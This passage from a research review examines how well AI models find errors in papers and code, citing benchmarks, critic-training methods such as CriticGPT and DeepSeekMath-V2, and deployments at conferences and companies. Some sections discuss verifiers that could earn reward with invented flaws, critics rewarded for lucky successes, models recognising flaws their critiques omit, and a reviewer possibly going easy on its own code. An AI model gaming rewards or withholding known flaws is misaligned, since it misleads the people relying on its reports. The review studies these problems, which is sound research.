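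Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the original best score of 21.1%, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in four runs. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, though one of them checked every grade by hand. The newer models are probably better, but by less than the jump from 21.1% suggests. The web searches might also have helped the tool, since withdrawal notices and PubPeer comments are public.

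The study gives no precision for either system. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical model that lists ten issues per pass and has a 10% chance each time of including the critical one. After ten passes, a person has about 100 issues to read, and there is a 35% chance that the critical one isn't among them.

### Searching published papers for errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, without starting from known errors. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or figures that contradict the text, and another tried to remove false alarms. They told both copies to ignore matters of judgement, such as whether an experiment was well designed.

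The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To find out how many flags were right, the researchers sampled 60 papers that the checker had marked as containing a potentially serious mistake. They read all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged 86 serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader.

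One paper on optimal control used a mathematical step that is invalid for the kind of policy it studied, which undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Another gave a data set's size as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million, a false premise like the wrong design figure in the bridge memo. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training data.

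Many false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, and the checker flagged the result. Other false alarms arose when a paper used an unusual symbol that it had properly defined.

The 83.2% precision is good evidence that GPT-5 can produce flags that are mostly worth reading on technical papers. But the people who confirmed the flags had built the checker, and every paper in the sample had at least one flag for a serious mistake, so precision on an average paper could be lower.

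### Why unlisted errors distort precision

SPOT reports a precision of 6.1% for o3, while Bianchi and colleagues report 83.2% for their checker. The two systems flagged similar numbers of issues per paper, about 3.8 for o3 (inferred from SPOT's figures) and 4.7 for the checker. Much of the difference in precision comes from how each study decides that a flag is wrong. SPOT counts every flag outside its list of errors as a false alarm, and most of its papers have only one listed error. Because o3 raised more than three times as many flags as there were listed errors, its precision could have been only about 29% even if it had found them all.

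Suppose a paper has one listed error and four others that nobody has noticed. A reviewer that finds the listed error and three of the others, and raises one false alarm, has a true precision of 80%. A test that counts only the listed error as correct would report 20%. Son and colleagues argue that such cases are very rare, since their experts found only one genuine unlisted error, a wrong unit. But they examined only a few papers closely, and Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that unnoticed minor errors are common, at least in machine learning.

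The same problem affects planted errors, because the original paper may already have had flaws. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this risk. They report only whether a model found the planted error, so other passages it flags don't count as false alarms. Still, if a model ranks a genuine flaw above the planted one, it may not get credit for finding the planted one.

So o3's true precision on SPOT was probably higher than 6.1%, but experts would have to read all the flags to determine how much higher. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the precision and recall of twelve models' review comments on papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but made only 26.6% of the points in a human rubric. The Claude Opus models had a precision of 71–76% and made 38–39% of the points. The comments were not limited to claims of error,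 but the results show that precise reviewers can leave out many important points.

### Planted and natural errors compared

No study described here tested the same model on planted and natural errors in the same papers, so none can show directly which kind is easier to find. The overall recall figures for the two kinds overlap.

| Errors | Reviewer | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by Bianchi and colleagues in their own papers | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% |
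| FLAWS, planted and filtered | GPT-5, ten passages | 39.1% |
| SPOT, natural, detectable from text | o3 | 34.6% |
| SPOT, natural, equations and proofs only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% |

GPT-5 did much better on Bianchi and colleagues' planted errors than on those in FLAWS, which suggests that how researchers plant and filter errors matters at least as much as whether the errors are natural. Errors planted without much care seem easy to catch. Litvak (2026) reports in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that models caught nearly all of his first set of errors in psychology papers, so he had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting text.

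In Litvak's final test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten papers, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems in his results caught 93, but they made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Litvak didn't check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. He also found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors, whereas repeated runs in SPOT found many more.

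A planted error can be easy to find if it contradicts text the researchers left unchanged. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in an abstract while leaving 2.25 in the results. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two numbers, without understanding the research. If the paper's author had measured the speed-up badly, the same wrong figure would appear throughout, so comparing numbers wouldn't reveal the error.

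Natural errors avoid this artificiality, but SPOT includes only those that the authors admitted. Authors will more readily admit a wrong equation than a badly designed study, and only two of SPOT's 91 errors concern the experimental setup. FLAWS includes only errors that can be detected from the paper alone and that invalidate a specific claim. Neither test would include a research question that was not worth asking.

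### Which errors reviewers catch and miss

Models tend to do best on mathematics. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught 66.7% of planted errors in formulas, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in running text and 53.8% in cross-references. The test had only 90 errors in total, so these differences are suggestive at most. The low score on cross-references is odd, because checking whether "Table 3" should be "Table 4" takes no expertise. The checker may not have checked them all.

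In SPOT, detection rates differed much more between error types. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, found 44.4% of the duplicated images and less than 5% of the equation errors.

How well models find errors also depends on their instructions. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and models found seven of the errors. Xi and colleagues note that the models in that study did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked specifically to find errors.

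General reviews by newer systems still miss most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27% of the errors. It often missed inconsistent numbers and claims that reversed cause and effect. In some cases, it had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review, so counting only the errors in finished reviews can understate how many the system detected.

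Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a public record of a study's plan made before the data are collected). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them.

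## Models trained to write critiques

Most of the reviewers described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Researchers can also train a model specifically to write critiques, but they need a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues relied on people for this, training OpenAI models to imitate critiques that paid labellers had written of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

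To test whether such critiques help people, the researchers asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws without taking much longer. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone.

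A longer list could mean that labellers were accepting bad objections, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and describe the flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help raised recall with little or no loss of precision.

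Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in omissions. The model could find omissions by comparing the summary with the original passage, but someone reviewing the bridge memo has no source text that mentions the ring road.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without saying what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing a model's abilities to generate answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to critique them. They put all three on one scale by asking how good an answer each ability leads to:

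- Generation: the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination: the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- Critique: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious one wins.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good. Choosing perfectly between two answers would give a good one 75% of the time. If selecting by the model's own yes-or-no judgement gives a good answer 65% of the time and selecting by its critiques does so 58% of the time, the gap between discrimination and critique is seven percentage points. A gap like this suggests that the model can detect some flaws that its critiques leave out, so people who rely on the critiques would miss them.

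The researchers found that yes-or-no judgements did better than critiques for summaries and satisfiability problems, while critiques did better for addition and a reading test. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as the models got larger.

A gap can also have other causes. The researchers note that a model judging summaries might mark one down because it recognises a careless writer's style, without finding a specific flaw. The critique score, on the other hand, benefits from human checking, since a model can offer a doubtful objection and a person can reject it, while nobody corrects a wrong yes-or-no verdict.

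In their later study of code review, McAleese and colleagues trained models to say whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore an unreliable measure of what a model can recognise, and the gap is at best a rough estimate of what the model recognises but does not say.

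### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family, and the training had four steps:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT has written. They describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rate these alongside their own description of the bug.
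3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the critic so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

Inserting bugs takes a lot of work, but it makes the ratings more reliable. When raters compared critiques of ordinary code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

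The researchers also added a search that controls how long a critique is. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code. The search forces it to start a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation. After four rounds, it has 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of quoted pieces of code.

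The researchers choose m, the amount added to a critique's reward score for each comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 2.0, while another has five comments and a score of 1.4. If m is 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. If m is 0.3, the long one does, 2.9 to 2.6. A user who wants more bugs caught can therefore raise m without retraining the model. In its standard setting, CriticGPT made about four comments per critique.

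### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

Contractors preferred models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's in 62.8% of comparisons on natural errors. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary code review, although people had already caught all the natural errors and found them easier to spot than the inserted ones.

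The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library. McAleese and colleagues say it must be possible to find people who would beat current models, so their result doesn't show that CriticGPT was better than top experts.

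They also tested a version of the critic without the search on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters saw flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

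This is good evidence that critiques make people notice more flaws, but some of the difference may have other causes. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. Reviewers may also have believed some false objections, since nobody checked their new ratings independently. In the other 76% of cases, the flag didn't lead to a substantially lower rating, so most of the flags on these answers were wrong, minor or unconvincing.

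Critiques with more claims are more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. In one published example, the task was to write a program that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also included a nitpick, that the code opened files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing to them.

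The researchers then had contractors start from CriticGPT's critique and delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone, and much more comprehensive than critiques people wrote without help. They also had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, probably because checking a specific objection is easier than finding a flaw. But they still had more invented bugs and nitpicks than critiques by people working alone, so the contractors missed some false objections.

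Even with this training, CriticGPT still had a high rate of nitpicks and invented bugs. The code it reviewed was also short and came without other files, unlike the projects OpenAI's later code reviewer works on. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to describe in a single comment.

A less prominent experiment in the same study tested whether critiques help people judge solutions correctly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving them a critique of each solution didn't significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version without the search, so CriticGPT might have done better. Still, the result suggests that seeing more objections doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more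 accurate.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to correct revisions

Human ratings are expensive, and raters can be wrong about which critique is more useful. For code, automated tests can provide the training signal instead. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues rewarded a critique if another model read it and revised its own program into one that passed every test.

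CTRL trains a critic in two stages. In the first, the critic writes critiques while looking at the test results, then learns to produce the same critiques without them. In the second, which uses reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and a fixed model revises the program separately for each one. If only one of four critiques leads to a passing program, training makes that critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four lead to the same outcome, the critic learns nothing from the group.

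The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, the open model that the critic started from, wrote and revised the programs. Figures are percentages of all solutions.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong solutions put right | Right solutions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
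| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, after its first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, fully trained | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds of revision | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The trained critic repaired about as many solutions as GPT-4o. It did better overall because it turned fewer correct solutions into wrong ones, about 11% compared with 26% for GPT-4o.

The first stage accounted for nearly all of the improvement in judging whether a program was correct, but barely improved the revisions. The second stage, reinforcement learning, improved the revisions with almost no further gain in judgement. A critic can therefore get better at judging correctness without giving more useful advice.

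Xie and colleagues also report that the critic can help a stronger model, but the evidence is mixed. On CodeContests, its critiques raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o improved more with critiques from the untrained Qwen model.

Rewarding a critic for the revisions it prompts can also distort its judgement. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this reward on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding correct revisions, or improvements over the first answer, made the critic too cautious, and it encouraged the revising model to keep wrong answers. Giving a larger reward for correcting a wrong answer than for preserving a right one made the critic too aggressive, and the revising model changed more right answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind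 of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

To solve this, they first trained the critic to judge whether an answer is correct. They then rewarded successful revisions as well as correct verdicts. They report that this raised performance by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training, for a critic and reviser of the Qwen2.5-7B size.

Neither of these rewards requires the critique to be right about the flaw. GPT-3.5 got the right answer to the gift-bag problem after identifying a true statement as the error, and a critic can learn from such lucky successes. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a similar problem with rewarding verdicts, where a critique that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Its method has the model revise several times after each critique and adds a reward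 based on how many revisions are correct, so one lucky revision counts for less.

*RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for verdicts and revisions. Its critic could locate wrong steps on ProcessBench even though its training data had no labels for individual steps. This suggests that indirect rewards can teach a model to find flaws as well as to guess whether an answer is wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a related idea to science questions, with different rewards for correcting a wrong answer, making a right one wrong, and leaving either unchanged.

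### Checking that the reported flaws are real

A proof has no test suite that a program can run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore started with expert scores when they trained a verifier of proofs for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and then score it. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

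1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

A weakness of this reward is that the verifier gets the full reward for correctly scoring a proof 0, even if every problem it lists is made up.

To close this loophole, experts also rated whether the problems on the verifier's lists existed and justified its score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier therefore gets no reward for an invented list rated 0, even if its score is accurate.

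The average quality score of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. This supports the idea that researchers can improve a model's reasons separately from its verdicts. But the quality scores come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from that same model. It may have learned to write lists that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts, so ratings by independent experts would be much stronger evidence.

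Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs and evaluate them. Before this training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-evaluation at 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof can receive 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong, but receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation receives 1.

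As the proofs improved, people found their flaws harder to label. The researchers had the verifier review each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof got a 1. The researchers left unclear cases out of the data or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

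The finished model used the same approach to solve competition problems. It kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them until one passed all 64 checks or the search reached its limit. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

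Repeated checking can make up for a verifier that often misses a flaw. If each of 64 independent checks had a 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one would catch it 96% of the time. But a kind of flaw that the verifier never recognises would pass every check. The experts' grades suggest that this wasn't a serious problem on most of these competition questions, but they don't show how often a single check misses a flaw or rejects a sound proof.

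### Whether the skill transfers

Training a critic on code may also make it better at reviewing other material. CriticGPT trained mainly on code, and its results on answers rated flawless are some evidence of this. The CTRL critic also trained on code, and it picked the better of two responses 64.3% of the time on a test covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. But a model without this training can already do this to some extent, so the score alone doesn't show that the training helped.

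Xi, Huang and colleagues measured transfer more directly. The critic that improved performance by 9.02% on familiar kinds of task improved it by 5.70% on unfamiliar ones, so much of the benefit carried over. However, the unfamiliar tasks still had answers that a program can check.

Smaller changes of subject have given similar results. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a critic to guide coding agents, using only records of work in Python. On 300 problems in nine other programming languages, the critic raised the share solved from 9.7% to 11.7% for one agent and from 1.3% to 3.3% for another. Each gain is only about six problems, so the result is encouraging but fragile.

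*CodeScaler* (2026) trained a reward model only on code and found that it scored higher than an existing reward model on chat (83.0 against 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 against 75.0). However, a reward model only outputs a score, so it can get better at recognising good answers without getting better at explaining flaws.

Some kinds of criticism probably transfer between subjects better than others. *CritICL* (2026) gave models critiques of earlier mistakes to read before answering new questions, without training a critic. On mathematics questions, the models averaged 59.7 with critiques from mathematics and 58.4 with critiques from graduate-level science. *CritICL* suggests that unsupported assumptions and skipped steps are common to both subjects, whereas misused formulas and confused scientific concepts are more specific. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, critiques from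 other subjects might help models review policy memos, but the experiment didn't test arguments outside science and mathematics.

### A critic trained on prose

Prose has no test suites or answer keys, so training a critic on it requires another source of rewards. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained small critics on creative writing and research reports, using a language model as the judge. The judge read the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It assessed whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer model followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether everything still fitted the task. It then gave the critique a reward from 1 to 10.

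The researchers tested the critiques on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The first drafts averaged 72.33 points, and Qwen3-8B revised them in every condition.

| Feedback given to the writer | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique by gpt-oss-120B, a much larger untrained critic | +1.49 |
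| A critic rewarded only for the quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| A critic rewarded only for better revisions | +2.11 |
| A critic trained with the full reward | +2.78 |

The first three rows are controls. They show that trying again without a critique accounts for about a third of the gain, and that the critic's advice helped only when it was about the right draft. The small trained critic also beat one about 15 times larger. The gains are small in absolute terms, but they are hard to explain unless the critiques contained useful, specific information.

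A critique can contain useful information, however, without being correct. The model gpt-oss-120B judged whether each weakness was real, and it was prompted to do this rather than fine-tuned on people's ratings of arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts it rechecked. This agreement makes it less likely that the rewards reflect one model's quirks, but both models could misjudge good writing in the same ways.

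Kim and colleagues also trained the writer model on its own successful revisions, and three students compared the new drafts blind. On 50 prompts, they preferred drafts from the writer trained with the small critic's help to drafts from the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's help by 35 to 7. They judged the finished writing, so their preferences don't measure how many flaws the critic found or how many it invented.

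The research reports are closer to policy analysis than creative writing is. After the same training, the share of expected key points that a report supported rose from 71.9% to 75.2%. The share that it contradicted went from 1.15% to 1.09%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The reports became more complete, but the study offers no clear evidence that they became more accurate. They contradicted so few key points before the training that there was little room for improvement.

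In the same study, the judge rated critiques from larger untrained critics more highly, but these critiques led to little or no additional improvement when the same model did the revising. Larger writer models improved more than smaller ones when given the same critiques. A critic trained for Qwen3-8B helped that model more than critics trained for two smaller models did.

Training a critic to suit a particular writer makes sense if the aim is a better draft. It is less suitable if the aim is to find the most important flaw, because the critic gets little reward for identifying a problem the writer can't fix. A critic of the bridge memo might learn to ask for a clearer summary of the traffic figures, which a model can easily provide. It would have less reason to object that nobody has inspected the bridge, because rewriting the memo can't supply an inspection.

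## What has been observed of AI reviewers in use

When people use a reviewer in their daily work, there is usually no list of the flaws it should have found. Researchers instead record what people do after reading its comments, or ask them whether the comments helped. This measures usefulness, which can differ a lot from correctness. The official with the bridge memo might delete a true sentence because a reviewer objected to it, or ignore a good objection because the council meets tomorrow.

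Most of the field data come from code review. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, and others comment on particular lines before the project's maintainers accept it.

### OpenAI's account of its code reviewer

OpenAI trained a reviewer as part of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

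P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through distraction and lost trust. A comment that is correct with probability P is then worth 60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) = 70P − 15 minutes, so it is worth making if P is above about 21%. A typo correction that saves 3 minutes isn't worth suggesting even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes 5. Users can adjust how selective the reviewer is by telling it to report only the most critical issues or as many as possible.

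Many earlier AI code reviewers saw only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. Changing a reviewer's threshold for reporting an issue usually improves either recall or precision and worsens the other, but giving the reviewer more information can improve both.

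Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on people's code. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it reviews its own code more leniently, and they find the similar rates reassuring. This is weak evidence, since a flaw the model misses in its own code produces no comment and so doesn't affect the percentage of comments that lead to a change.

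The researchers also tested the reviewer's recall on known issues in OpenAI's code, which an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a smaller share of these issues in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The researchers acknowledge that such a test can't measure how many undiscovered issues the reviewer finds.

All these figures come from the company that sells the reviewer, which doesn't explain in its post how it decided that a change addressed a comment. The company also reports that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, although people who react may not be typical users. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen accepted code need fewer bug fixes later, which is a more relevant outcome, but they give no numbers.

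### Independent studies of code review

University researchers have measured what happens to AI reviewers' comments on public projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 projects and counted how many discussions had been marked as resolved. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and counted a code suggestion as adopted only if the accepted code was closer to the suggestion than to the original.

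| Source | Who measured it | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The reviewer's maker | The author changed the code in response to a comment | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | University researchers | Someone marked the discussion resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | University researchers | The project adopted the suggested code | AI reviewers 16.6%, people 56.5% |

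The independent figure for Codex is close to OpenAI's own, but the two measure different things. A programmer can mark a discussion resolved after fixing the code, after deciding that the comment is wrong, or to clear the page. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point about a figure from the appliance maker Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were marked resolved. Applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are separate outcomes. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, AI agents had closed about 1,600 of the discussions themselves.

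An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which the programmer had replied. In 114 of them, the programmer accepted the comment but never marked it resolved. In 112, the programmer said the code was deliberately written that way, often for project-specific reasons that the reviewer couldn't see. In 67, the comment was incorrect. But only about 7% of unresolved comments got any reply, so it isn't known why programmers left most of them unresolved.

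How easy a comment is to act on also affects these rates. The strongest predictor of whether programmers resolved a comment was whether it included code they could apply directly, and they were less likely to act on long comments. Copilot's rate may be high partly because about a fifth of its resolved comments concerned documentation, which is usually easy to change. For Cursor and Codex, 88% of resolved comments concerned code that didn't work as it should.

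Zhong and colleagues' stricter measure gives a much lower adoption rate for AI reviewers. Projects adopted roughly 14,600 of the 88,011 code suggestions made by AI reviewers (about 17%) and 14,500 of the 25,673 made by people (about 56%). The numbers adopted were similar, but programmers also had about 73,000 other suggestions from AI reviewers to read or ignore, compared with about 11,000 from people.

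The 16.6% figure understates how often the AI reviewers found a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that projects didn't adopt, and in 24.0% of these cases the programmer fixed the problem in another way. Another 28.7% were incorrect, and 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled.

Human and AI reviewers also commented on different things. More than 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such questions can expose unstated assumptions, but they contain no suggested code, so they don't count towards the adoption rate.

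Some studies measure time instead. *DeputyDev* (2025), by the makers of another AI reviewer, reports a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which the tool shortened reviews. Reviews could have been shorter because the tool did some of the work or because people read less carefully. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests.

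### A randomised trial at ICLR 2025

Of these code studies, only the experiment on review times can show what would have happened without the AI comments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) could also show this for peer review, because it assigned AI feedback at random at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference.

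The system commented on people's reviews rather than reviewing the papers itself. It looked for three kinds of problem: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. An hour after someone submitted a review, the system sent its comments privately to that reviewer, who could revise the review or ignore the comments. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups. They selected all of the reviews for feedback in one group, half in another and none in the third.

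Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews selected for feedback that got none, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. Even if none of those were revised, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback caused many revisions.

Whether the revisions improved the reviews is less certain. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviews by people who had used more than 60% of the feedback, while reviewers overall used about 18% of the system's comments. The 89% figure therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice. The raters may also have preferred the added detail whether or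 not it was correct.

The feedback rarely dealt with factual mistakes. The system could only say a reviewer had misread the paper if it quoted the passage that showed this, so it mostly commented on vagueness. In one exception, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3, which is more precise but doesn't identify a flaw in the paper.

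Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The feedback may still have been useful, since clearer reviews can help authors without changing the decision. The trial is good evidence that AI feedback leads people to write more specific critiques, but it didn't test whether those critiques were more often right.

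### AI reviews of every paper at AAAI-26

The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had an AI system review papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one review labelled as AI-written and at least two by people. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. The system checked each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

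Authors and committee members could fill in a survey about each review, human or AI. Of those who answered about an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% didn't. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own.

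These comparisons are hard to interpret because participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be because the AI reviews were more thorough, but authors may also resent human reviewers, who can recommend rejecting their papers.

Committee members' answers about missed points are more informative, because the members could compare the AI review with their own reading of the paper. 46.6% of them agreed that it raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. This last figure doesn't measure how many reviews were right, since a correct objection may be too minor to matter, or the reader may have already noticed it.

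Biswas and colleagues also tested the AAAI-26 system on planted errors, which is unusual among these deployments. They used one language model to insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and another to judge whether each review identified the error.

| What the error affected | Errors planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
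| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| The paper's story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

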